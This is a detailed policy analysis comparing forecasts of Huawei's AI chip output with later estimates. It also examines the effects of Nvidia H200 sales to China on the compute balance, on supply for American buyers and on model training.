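The percentages are based on precedents. Nvidia earned 26% of its revenue in China before the 2022 controls. The 45% figure reflects 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling chipmaking machines and several foreign suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China. The 4% figure is based on the assumption that smugglers maintain their 2024 share, when they moved 140,000 chips by a think tank's estimate.

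The October report also estimates factory capacity. The formula does not use these estimates, but they are why IFP believed Chinese output would stay small. IFP estimated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced logic dies in 2025, after adjusting for the transistor density of each process. If 60% of American dies and 12.5% of Chinese dies work, the advantage in working dies is 170 to 180 times. For HBM, IFP put the advantage at 3,090 times in 2025 and 70 times in 2026, when it expected CXMT to make 2.2 million stacks.

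### From Blackwell to the H200

IFP changed three assumptions for the H200. China spends the same amount in each scenario, but H200 clusters provide only 70% as much training compute per dollar. The Chinese government adds up to $15 billion in subsidies, which is too little to close that gap. China also keeps smuggling some Blackwells, since it can't buy them legally. IFP calculated every result twice, once in FP8 and once with FP4.

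The 31-fold American lead could be as low as 21-fold or as high as 49-fold, depending on the number format. FP4 raises a B300's TPP by half compared with FP8. Without that increase, China's chips equal about 250,000 B300s, 50% more than before, and the lead falls to 21-fold. If American developers can make full use of FP4, a B300 runs three times as fast as it does in FP8. IFP applies this gain to 70% of American compute, which is Nvidia's 63% plus half of Google's 13%. It counts only half of Google's share because Google's chips can use 4-bit numbers for inference but not for training. American compute is then 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 = 2.4 times its FP8 level, and the lead rises to 49-fold.

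In its web version, IFP puts the lead with unlimited H200 sales at 1.3 to 4.0 times in FP8 and 2.1 to 6.7 times with FP4, but the summary gives the lowest value as 1.2. IFP's earlier PDF, dated December 7, has the same mismatch. Both versions also describe the FP8 figures as those in which American companies are using FP4, where a "not" is evidently missing. The formula supports that reading, since it gives 3.9 in FP8 and 6.6 with FP4 for the smallest level of legal sales, with 4% smuggling and no subsidies.

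The three levels of legal sales come to about 2, 3.5 and 5.5 million H200s before subsidies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also cites IFP's forecast that China would buy more than 2 million chips within a year if there were no restrictions. Carnegie argued that the real question was whether China would get a few hundred thousand chips of this class or several million.

### Similar ranges from different comparisons

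McGuire's percentages imply that Nvidia would make about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 26 to 52 times as much compute as Huawei. This is close to IFP's range of 21 to 49 but doesn't confirm it, because the two ranges reflect different uncertainties. McGuire's range comes from uncertainty about Huawei's output. IFP used a single figure for Chinese output, and its range reflects uncertainty about how far developers would adopt FP4.

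The comparisons also cover different producers. McGuire compares only Nvidia and Huawei, and counts all of Nvidia's production, wherever it goes. IFP includes Google, Amazon and the other American designers, leaves out the quarter of American output that goes to partner countries, and adds Huawei's Chinese rivals. McGuire thought including the other producers would favour the United States even more, because Google's chips would add 34% to Nvidia's compute in 2025, while 300,000 chips from Cambricon would add only 12% to Huawei's.

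McGuire wrote that relying on TPP leaves out the benefits of FP8 and FP4. That is only partly true of FP4, because McGuire's TPP figures for Nvidia's newest chips already include the 50% gain from FP4.

### Officials and Nvidia rated Huawei higher

The case for selling the H200 to China rested partly on a higher estimate of Huawei's capabilities. According to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), Trump concluded that the H200 carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding the market to overwhelm Huawei.

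A letter from the House Select Committee on China quotes a report that officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 to perform as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a system of 72 Blackwell chips. That may be right, but a CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips, so the comparison is of little use for estimating how much compute Huawei can supply to China. The officials' estimate of "a few million" 910Cs in 2026 is more useful. Three million would equal 2.3 to 2.4 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times what Epoch AI now estimates for all of Huawei's chips this year.

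McGuire responded to the system comparison by counting systems. Even in the high case, Huawei would have made fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of its larger SuperPods by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks. This count exaggerates Nvidia's advantage, because a SuperPod holds 8,192 chips and a rack holds 72. Comparing total compute is fairer and still heavily favours Nvidia.

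Nvidia told the government, in a report that The Wire China reviewed, that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". Nvidia's estimate that Huawei sold 1 million chips in 2025 has held up fairly well. It is 25% above Epoch AI's later figure of 800,000, while McGuire's median was half of Epoch AI's figure and the Commerce Department's ceiling was a quarter of it. But a million chips could not have met global demand. Lennart Heim puts American production over 2025 and 2026 at more than 60 million 910C-equivalents, while Huawei's production over the same two years comes to about 1.8 million by Epoch AI's estimates.

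One could also support selling some H200s without rating Huawei highly. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues for limited sales, with a cap that protects the American lead in total compute. As a rough illustration, IFP's formula implies that the United States would have kept a tenfold lead in FP8 compute if China had bought up to about 670,000 H200s, assuming no smuggling and a supply that could expand.

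### Bank and broker forecasts

Brokers' estimates of Huawei's 2025 output were more accurate than McGuire's median. In May 2025, Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho Securities forecast that Huawei would ship 700,000 Ascend chips that year, despite a yield of only around 30% for the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). His forecast matched Bernstein's estimate.

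For 2026, banks and market researchers mostly forecast how suppliers would divide the Chinese market. On December 5, three days before Trump's announcement, Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall from 66% in 2024 to 54% in 2025 and 8% in 2026, with Huawei taking about half the market, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). TrendForce was more cautious that month. According to Tom's Hardware, it expected Chinese suppliers together to capture about half of a high-end market that would grow by more than 60%.

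Bernstein's longer forecast is the most optimistic about Chinese supply. Forkast reports that Bernstein expects domestic chips to meet 55% of Chinese demand in 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and domestic capacity to exceed demand by 2028. The dollar figures behind this appear in AIGazine's *China AI Chip Market*, a secondary source of uncertain quality:

| | 2025 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese demand | $37 billion | $69 billion | $88 billion |
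| Domestic supply | $16 billion | $39 billion | $91 billion |

The forecast depends on domestic supply growing by 133% in 2028, but Epoch AI's memory estimates suggest much slower growth.

Dollar value is also a poor measure of compute. In September 2026, Huawei was quoting about $37,000 for a 950DT, or about $73,000 per H100-equivalent, while Nvidia was asking about $27,000 for an H200. At those prices, Huawei's chip provides a little over a third as much processing power per dollar as Nvidia's. Domestic supply could therefore equal demand in dollars and still leave Chinese developers with far less compute than the same money would buy from Nvidia.

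So far, Bernstein seems to have been right about Nvidia and to have overestimated Huawei. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October would be 3% to 6% of a market of between $37 billion and $69 billion. Sales of weaker, unlicensed cards would raise that share. The $12 billion that Huawei expects from AI processors in 2026 would be 17% to 32% of the same market, well short of half. Chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud may account for part of the shortfall. Bernstein may have been right about Nvidia partly by luck, because it made its forecast before Washington approved the H200, and Beijing then held back most of the imports.

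Shares of chips shipped are even harder to interpret. IDC, a market research firm, counted about 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025, 55% of the total, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Nvidia's H20 revenue corresponds to only about 400,000 cards, so IDC must have included many weaker ones.

DIGITIMES, which counts only high-end chips, forecasts 2.12 million from Chinese companies in 2026, a rise of 136%. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, while IDC counted 1.65 million. DIGITIMES expects the Chinese companies to hold only about 13% of the world market in 2026.

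### Huawei's output against the forecasts

Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 matches McGuire's high case. IDC's count of about 812,000, reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, gives some further support, although it may include weaker cards.

McGuire was wrong to describe 800,000 as double the highest public estimate. *Huawei's AI chip production boom*, in The Decoder, reported that SemiAnalysis had already projected 805,000. McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis a forecast of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which resembles SemiAnalysis's estimate of how many chips Chinese-made memory could support in 2026.

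| Forecast of Huawei's output | Forecast (million H100-equivalents) | Later estimates (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, 2025, median | 0.30–0.32 | 0.39–0.53 |
| McGuire, 2025, high | 0.61–0.63 | 0.39–0.53 |
| McGuire, 2026, median | 0.63–0.65 | 0.88 |
| McGuire, 2026, high | 1.27–1.30 | 0.88 |
| IFP, 2026 | 0.23–0.61 | 0.88 |
| White House officials, 2026, if "a few" is three | 2.3–2.4 | 0.88 |

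The 2025 figures match less closely in compute than in number of chips, because 200,000 of Epoch AI's 800,000 chips are older 910Bs. For 2026, Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips fall exactly halfway between McGuire's two cases, but their compute is closer to the median case because fewer of them are 910Cs. The 2026 figure is also an estimate, and the slow start of Chinese HBM suggests it may be too high.

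McGuire's main conclusion still holds. Epoch AI puts Huawei's compute in 2026 at 3.8% of Nvidia's, close to the 4% in McGuire's high case. Huawei's compute also seems to be falling relative to Nvidia's, as McGuire predicted. IFP's production figures for 2025 imply that Nvidia made about 7.5 million H100-equivalents in FP8 that year, so Huawei's 530,000 would have been about 7% of that. Nvidia's chip output has grown more slowly than McGuire assumed, to 5.9 million instead of 6.75 million, but its newer chips are much faster.

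McGuire interpreted Huawei's roadmap less successfully. The 950 is slower than the 910C, which McGuire saw as a possible sign that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful chips in volume. They probably were, but Huawei also worked around the problem by using smaller dies in the 950 and slower memory in the 950PR, and these changes are a large part of why its output has risen.

IFP underestimated Huawei for a similar reason. It averaged two forecasts for 2026, both for chips that need HBM, and Epoch AI's estimate is 45% above the higher one. But IFP was right that Chinese HBM would be scarce, and CXMT seems to have made much less than the 2.2 million stacks IFP expected.

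IFP's forecast of a 21-fold lead has held up better than the figures it was based on. Measured in FP8, IFP's inputs imply 11 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia in 2026 and 420,000 for Huawei, a ratio of 26. Epoch AI's later figures are 23 million and 880,000, about twice as high for both companies, so the ratio is still 26. The match is partly luck, since the ratio would be about 30 if Huawei got no usable Chinese HBM this year and found no substitute.

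IFP's assumption that other Chinese designers would add 50% to Huawei's compute also looks reasonable. IDC's figures put their 2025 total at about 838,000 chips, slightly more than Huawei's, including 265,000 from Alibaba and 116,000 each from Baidu and Cambricon. If all these chips were as fast as Cambricon's best, which McGuire rates at 80% of Nvidia's old A100, they would add about 40% to Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's compute.

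### H200 sales against the scenarios

By November 2026, mainland companies had received at most about 90,000 H200s through licensed sales, 3% of the three million in McGuire's scenario and less than 5% of the smallest legal-export level in IFP's. McGuire and IFP had predicted only what would follow if China bought these quantities, not that it would buy them. US limits also ruled out the larger scenarios, since the ten approved buyers could buy at most a million chips.

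But both had misjudged Beijing, which still restricted imports even though domestic chips could not meet demand. McGuire had thought China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". The Institute for Progress had expected the shortage to make Chinese import restrictions short-lived or narrower.

There were early signs that China might not accept the H200. Huang said before the approval that he had no idea whether it would, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. On December 12, four days after the announcement, the White House AI adviser David Sacks said China was rejecting the chips, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Sacks had backed the sales as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market.

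McGuire's claim about three million H200s still holds as a conditional statement. The chips would provide 3.4 times the computing power of Huawei's estimated 2026 output. The date of 2028 or 2029 may even be too early, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM in 2028.

Much smaller quantities would still matter. If total American and Chinese output in 2026 is about twice what IFP assumed, as Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia and Huawei suggest, the 90,000 H200s would reduce the American lead in FP8 from 21 times to about 19. If Beijing also admitted the 600,000 chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, the lead would fall to about 14.

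## Whether Nvidia sales add to Chinese supply or replace Huawei chips

Adding H200s to Huawei's output gives China's gain only if Huawei makes as many chips as it would have made without the sales. Otherwise:

net gain = Nvidia compute delivered − domestic compute displaced

Displaced compute means chips that Huawei or another Chinese company never makes because Nvidia took the order. If ByteDance buys H200s instead of 950DTs, but Huawei sells those 950DTs to the next customer in the queue, no compute is displaced.

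Suppose Beijing admits 200,000 H200s, the most it was reportedly considering in July. At about $27,000 each, they cost $5.4 billion. At Huawei's September price of about $37,000, the same money would buy 146,000 950DTs. If half of it would otherwise have gone to Huawei, and Huawei makes 73,000 fewer chips as a result, the gain in H100-equivalents is:

200,000 − (73,000 × 0.505) = 163,000

Even if Chinese buyers would otherwise have spent all the money on Huawei chips, China would still gain about 126,000 H100-equivalents, because the H200 provides nearly three times as much compute per dollar. The gain would disappear only if each H200 sold caused Huawei to make two fewer 950s.

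### Why the sales are mostly additive in the short run

Huawei seems able to sell every AI chip it makes. Liang reported in August that the 910C had sold out and that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200. Huawei then raised the price of the 950DT by at least 20% in two months, which would be unlikely if it were short of customers. Memory supply limits its output of the 910C and the 950DT, so losing some orders would shorten the queue without reducing production.

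Demand for Nvidia's chips also far exceeds what Huawei could supply. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Those chips would provide more than twice the compute of Huawei's estimated output for the year. Analysts Cao interviewed when Washington approved the sales also expected room for both American and Chinese chips.

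The 950PR may be an exception. Neither HBM nor wafers seem to limit its production, so output could depend on orders. But Huawei aims the chip at inference, which Beijing wants to keep for Chinese chips, so H200s should displace few 950PRs as long as companies comply with this.

Licensed H200s may displace smuggled Nvidia chips instead. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That much power would run about 1.1 million H200s, assuming 700 watts per chip and another 700 watts for servers and cooling.

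The gigawatt figure comes from SemiAnalysis's own data, but public trade statistics give it some support. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. This is partly because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. The gap also includes ordinary servers, but servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is typical of AI servers. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

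Buyers of smuggled chips would have good reason to switch to licensed ones. In October, the asking price for an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China was about $110,000 per chip, four times what Nvidia was asking for the H200 alone. If licensed sales made smuggling less profitable and so reduced it, the net gain would be smaller than the formula gives, even if Huawei lost no sales.

### Huang's argument about a protected market

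Jensen Huang argues that restricting Nvidia's sales helps Huawei. In remarks prepared for a closed-door House interview on December 1, 2026, he said that a ban could leave Huawei with a protected market in which to expand its scale, technology and standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He compared this to 5G, where he thinks the United States let China take the lead. In May 2025, he called China a $50 billion market that was "effectively closed to US industry" and said the restrictions had strengthened Chinese competitors.

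On this view, a ban sends Chinese buyers' money to Huawei, which can spend it on better chips and more production. Chinese developers have to write their software for Huawei's chips, which makes those chips more useful to later customers. Huawei then makes more chips in later years than it would have if it had competed with Nvidia, and can eventually sell them abroad. Two days later, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee more broadly, in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

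Others have independently made parts of this case. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast on the H20, gives as one argument for selling that Nvidia's presence makes it harder for Chinese chipmakers to find customers. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from a Washington think tank, stresses how hard it is to move between Nvidia's software and Huawei's. Developers who have already moved to Huawei may not want to switch back, so ITIF saw a limited period in which H200 sales could keep developers on American chips.

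Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, disagrees and says the United States should not sell China powerful chips at all. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia would earn money from the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

### How large the long-run effect would have to be

Huang's argument can be right even if every H200 sold today adds to China's compute, because it is about what Huawei makes later. To account for that, the formula has to cover several years and subtract all the domestic compute that the sales prevent.

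To offset the compute added by selling the 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong, the sales would have to reduce Huawei's later output by a total of 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 60% of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese memory in 2028, but only 3% to 5% of its rough figure for 2030. Over a long enough period, even a small reduction in Huawei's growth would offset the sales.

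But compute now is worth more than the same amount later, because everyone will have more by then. The 600,000 chips equal 2.6% of the compute Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship worldwide in 2026. The same share of Nvidia's expected 2028 output would be about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Huawei's projected output for that year. If compute matters mainly relative to what rivals have, slower growth in Huawei's production could not offset the sale by 2028.

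Nvidia's licensed sales to China fell from about a million H20s in 2024 to 400,000 in 2025, while Huawei's output rose from about 500,000 chips to 800,000. This supports Huang less than it first appears to, because Huawei had most of the parts before Nvidia's sales fell. McGuire dates TSMC's production of nearly three million Ascend dies to 2023 and 2024, and Chinese companies built up their stock of foreign HBM by the end of 2024. Competition from a million H20s did not stop Huawei from preparing to expand. This is only a partial test, because the H20 was a weak chip for training and US rules already kept Nvidia's better chips out of China.

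Huawei's response to earlier US restrictions also has limited relevance to a ban on Nvidia sales. Balbontin (2025), in another ITIF report, argues that those restrictions made Huawei more innovative. They cut Huawei off from suppliers, which forced it to develop its own operating system and chips. Barring Nvidia from selling to Huawei's customers would instead give Huawei more orders, and it already has more than it can fill.

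Extra orders could still raise Huawei's output through prices. If scarcity lets Huawei charge more for its chips, it can pay CXMT enough to switch wafers from ordinary memory, which is more profitable, to HBM. Large H200 sales would weaken that incentive. This price effect seems the most plausible way for a ban to increase Chinese output, but nobody has measured it, and Beijing could achieve the same result by subsidising HBM.

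### Beijing's import policy

Beijing already protects Huawei's market. In 2025 it told companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to stop buying Nvidia's H20s because of possible security backdoors, and by August Nvidia had asked its suppliers to suspend production, according to *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026), a brief from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank.

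The H200 has had a similarly uneven reception. Nvidia paused production in early March 2026 while it waited for Chinese import approval, then restarted within weeks after Huang said approval had come. Sizeable deliveries began only in August, under individual permits (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November Beijing was still leaving most of the H200s in Hong Kong, although Huawei's 910C had sold out months earlier.

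McGuire read Beijing's refusal of the H20 as bargaining. He reasoned that Chinese companies needed the chips so badly that Beijing must be holding out for better ones. The only alternative he saw, which he thought far less likely, was that Beijing did not realise how few chips China could make. Washington approved a much better chip, the H200, that December, which fits his reading, but Beijing then restricted that chip too. Beijing may now be holding out for Blackwell chips or looser controls on memory, though there is no public evidence that it has offered to admit H200s in return.

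Another interpretation is that Beijing believed China no longer needed Nvidia. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, written a week after China barred its big technology companies from buying Nvidia chips, called the ban a sign of faith in domestic capabilities. It cited as evidence a DeepSeek model trained on 1,000 Ascend chips. ByteDance alone received ten times that number of H200s in August 2026, and the shortages since then make it unlikely that officials consider current supply sufficient. They may still be confident about supply in a few years and willing to accept a shortage until then.

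Industrial policy explains more of the pattern. *PRC Industrial Policy in the U.S.-China Semiconductor Chip Competition* (Harwit, 2025) describes a state effort, backed by large investments, to remove American technology from Chinese supply chains. That effort has already given China a dominant position in older types of chip. A government with that aim would reserve as much demand as possible for domestic producers and allow imports only where those producers fall short.

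Analysts interviewed in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) described the H200 approvals as a step to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China pursues self-sufficiency. Li (2026), in *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI*, also expected China to allow limited imports for a few leading developers while it continued to push for self-reliance. This motive explains the small quantities and the preference for training better than bargaining does, although Beijing could be pursuing both aims.

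If this is right, the H200s that Beijing admits should displace very few Huawei chips, because officials select the uses that Huawei cannot serve. The policy also lends some support to Huang, since Beijing evidently thinks unrestricted imports would harm domestic chipmakers. But it weakens his case for licences, because a US licence does not help Nvidia sell chips that Beijing keeps out. Nvidia reported in a regulatory filing that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell all the H200s its licences covered. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (2025) goes further and argues that China admits foreign companies only until it has acquired their technology and can push them out.

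### What H200 production costs American buyers

Sales to China can also reduce the supply of chips for American customers. The January rule requires Nvidia to certify that this won't happen but gives no method for checking. IFP proposed a method in March 2026.

Its calculation starts from memory. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM3E, and a B200, a Blackwell chip more than twice as fast, uses eight stacks of the same type. If manufacturers cannot make any more HBM3E, each H200 takes the memory of 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75 B200s, so 100,000 H200s displace 75,000 B200s. In FP8, the compute lost for each H200 is:

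0.75 × 4,500 TFLOPS = 3,375 TFLOPS

That is 1.7 times the H200's 1,979 TFLOPS. The loss would be nearly twice the H200's performance if the memory would otherwise have gone into AMD's MI355X or Amazon's Trainium3, and about 2.6 times the H200's performance if it would have gone into Microsoft's Maia 200.

IFP presents these as maximum losses, and the result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

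| Source of the H200s | B200s lost per 100,000 H200s | Compute lost per H200 sold (H200 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| New production, HBM3E supply fixed | 75,000 | 1.7 |
| New production, 41% of the memory comes from extra output | 44,000 | 1.0 |
| New production, all of the memory comes from extra output | 0 | 0 |
| New production, logic dies scarce instead of memory | 50,000 | 1.1 |
| Stock that an American customer would have bought | 0 | 1.0 |
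| Stock that no American customer wants | 0 | 0 |

The row for logic dies assumes that a B200 needs twice as much scarce silicon as an H200, because the B200 has two dies, each about the size of the H200's single die. The table also assumes that American customers would have received every lost B200. IFP estimates that about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. If American customers would have received only that share of the lost B200s, the American loss in the first row falls from 1.7 to 1.3.

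For 2026, assuming fixed supply is more accurate than assuming full flexibility. The three main HBM manufacturers had sold all their planned output for the year. Samsung was expanding its HBM capacity by nearly 50%, but mostly for the next generation, HBM4. Nvidia reportedly moved factory capacity from the H200 to its new Vera Rubin chips during the March pause, which suggests that making more of one leaves less capacity for the other.

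IFP found much weaker evidence that selling from stock would hurt American buyers. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But the typical rental price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, so some American companies might have bought the chips at the price offered to China.

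Nvidia made about 250,000 more H200s between January and early March 2026. If all of those are among the 600,000 in Hong Kong and the rest came from stock, producing the new chips displaced up to 187,500 B200s, or about 430,000 H100-equivalents. The loss would average 0.7 H100-equivalents for each chip in Hong Kong, or somewhat more if the stockpile also includes H200s made after the restart. Refusing to export the H200s now would make them available to other buyers but would not bring back any B200s.

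Despite the ratio of 1.7, the sales would affect China's compute proportionally more than the United States'. Under IFP's method, with Epoch AI's later production figures, 100,000 newly made H200s would increase the compute China obtains in 2026 by about 8% and reduce the American total by about 0.6%. The American lead would therefore shrink mainly because China gained chips, even if HBM3E supply were completely fixed.

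## What the chips would add to training

Training a large model takes thousands of chips working on one job for weeks or months. Developers measure the size of the job by its training compute, the total number of calculations it takes, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The hardware gives an estimate:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

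Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that goes into the model's own calculations.

Washington reportedly lets each approved buyer purchase up to 100,000 H200s, which makes a convenient example. Suppose one company runs that many for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) on 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × (7.776 × 10⁶) = 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI, had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. The 100,000 H200s would do about 60% of that in 90 days and all of it in just under five months. But the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued for another year, the largest run would use 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, about eight times what the H200s would do in 90 days.

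Estimates for recent Chinese models are much smaller. They are usually based on the model instead of the hardware, and are calculated by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens in the training text and then by six. The factor of six comes from the roughly two operations per parameter needed to process each token and the roughly four more needed to work out how to adjust the parameters. Most large models now have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small share of the parameters is active for each token, so the calculation includes only the active ones.

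In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) applies this rule to LongCat-2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion at a time, so Cunningham estimates that training it on 35 trillion tokens took 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimate for Kimi K3, a stronger model from Moonshot, is 2.4 × 10²⁵. It is less certain because Moonshot has not said how much text it used, and Cunningham assumes the same 35 trillion tokens as for LongCat. If the estimates are roughly right, 100,000 H200s running for 90 days could do 13 times as much computation as Kimi K3's main training run required.

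### Utilisation on Ascend and on Nvidia

The same calculation for Huawei's Ascend chips needs a utilisation figure for them. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu team, reports 30.0% for a 718-billion-parameter model trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. At that rate, 100,000 910Cs would perform 1.7 to 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a little under 60% of the H200 figure. The 910C's rated 16-bit speed is more than three-quarters of the H200's, so its lower utilisation widens the gap considerably.

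*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports a newer, slightly better result. A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute reached 34.22% on 910Cs while post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Post-training refines a model after the much longer pre-training stage, in which it learns from trillions of tokens.

That work started from the open-source recipe, which achieved a utilisation of only 11.67%. The chips spent 52% of their working time on communication. Sparse attention, the step in which the model picks out the earlier text it needs, took about a quarter of the remaining time, mostly moving data while the arithmetic circuits sat idle. The big matrix multiplications kept those circuits more than 90% busy. The chips therefore compute efficiently when they have data, and better software alone got almost three times as much training out of the same chips.

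Nvidia's chips do not guarantee 40% either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pre-training on B300s, and 18% once restarts are included. An H200 cluster run that inefficiently would do less than a well-tuned cluster of as many 910Cs:

| 100,000 chips for 90 days | Peak at 16 bits (TFLOPS) | Utilisation | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 989 | 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| H200 | 989 | 21% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
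| Ascend 910C, best post-training result | 750–780 | 34% | 2.0–2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Ascend 910C, Huawei's Pangu result | 750–780 | 30% | 1.7–1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Ascend 910C, open-source recipe | 750–780 | 12% | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |
| H20 | 148 | 40% | 0.5 × 10²⁶ |

The 21% row shows a risk more than a forecast, since the B300 has more than twice the H200's peak performance and is harder to use fully. Even at 21% utilisation, a B300 delivers about 470 TFLOPS, twice what a 910C delivers at 30%, because its peak is much higher. Cunningham puts the advantage of the GB300, a version of the same Nvidia chip, at eight to ten times. Assuming that the Nvidia cluster trains in FP8 at 40% utilisation gives about the same figure.

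Training in FP8 at the same utilisation would double the H200 figure to 6.2 × 10²⁶. The 910C has no native FP8 support, so its figure would stay the same, and the H200's advantage would grow from 1.7 times to about 3.5 times. Huawei's newer 950DT does support FP8, and 100,000 of them at 30% utilisation would reach 2.3 × 10²⁶.

These figures don't account for time lost to breakdowns. When one machine fails, thousands of others may have to wait, and the developer restarts training from the last saved copy of the model. Cunningham assumes that training on Ascend clusters makes progress 40% to 75% of the time, which would cut the 910C's 1.7 to 1.8 × 10²⁶ to between 0.7 and 1.4 × 10²⁶. Nvidia clusters also lose time, though probably less. The two Ascend results come from clusters far smaller than 100,000 chips, and sustaining 30% at that size would be difficult.

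### The evidence from DeepSeek

Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* reports that DeepSeek found a 910C does about 60% as well as an H100 at inference, and that hand-tuned code could improve the result. McGuire treats this finding as evidence about training, which DeepSeek was not measuring. The training estimate above is also just under 60%, but that is a coincidence of the 30% and 40% assumptions.

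DeepSeek's experience of training on Ascend was worse. In August 2025 it emerged that the company had failed to complete a successful training run for its planned R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* lists the reported causes as unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in Huawei's software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. According to IFP, the Chinese government had made DeepSeek work with Huawei even though DeepSeek already had Nvidia chips.

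CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, the programming platform for Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI describes Chinese programming platforms as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented. Nvidia's lead comes partly from years of fixing faults found by demanding customers. Huawei could improve CANN the same way as more Chinese developers use its chips, and it is trying to speed this up. It has published many parts of CANN, and TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) reports that Huawei released the full training code for one of its own models in September.

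Huawei is changing its hardware for the same reason. Earlier Ascend chips applied each instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, which is efficient but awkward to program. The 950 also supports CUDA's programming style, as Epoch AI notes, so developers should find it easier to move their CUDA code to it.

### Models trained on Chinese chips in 2026

The R2 failure is no longer a good guide to what Ascend can do. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, June 2026) listed five models trained on Chinese chips and found that more laboratories were trying the chips for the earlier stages of training. The clearest case came in November. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how China Telecom pre-trained a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, using Huawei's training software. The model uses 17 billion parameters per token, about a third as many as LongCat.

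The largest claim is for LongCat-2.0, which Meituan said on June 30 it had trained and run entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Meituan did not name the manufacturer, but it said each accelerator had less memory than the 80 GB of Nvidia's H800. Cunningham therefore rules out the 910C, which has 128 GB, and suggests the older 910B or something similar. xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* points out that others have guessed the 910C from a clue about 64 GB per die. The two readings are easier to reconcile if Meituan counted each of a 910C's two dies as an accelerator. The cluster would then have held only about 25,000 finished 910Cs, but nobody has confirmed this.

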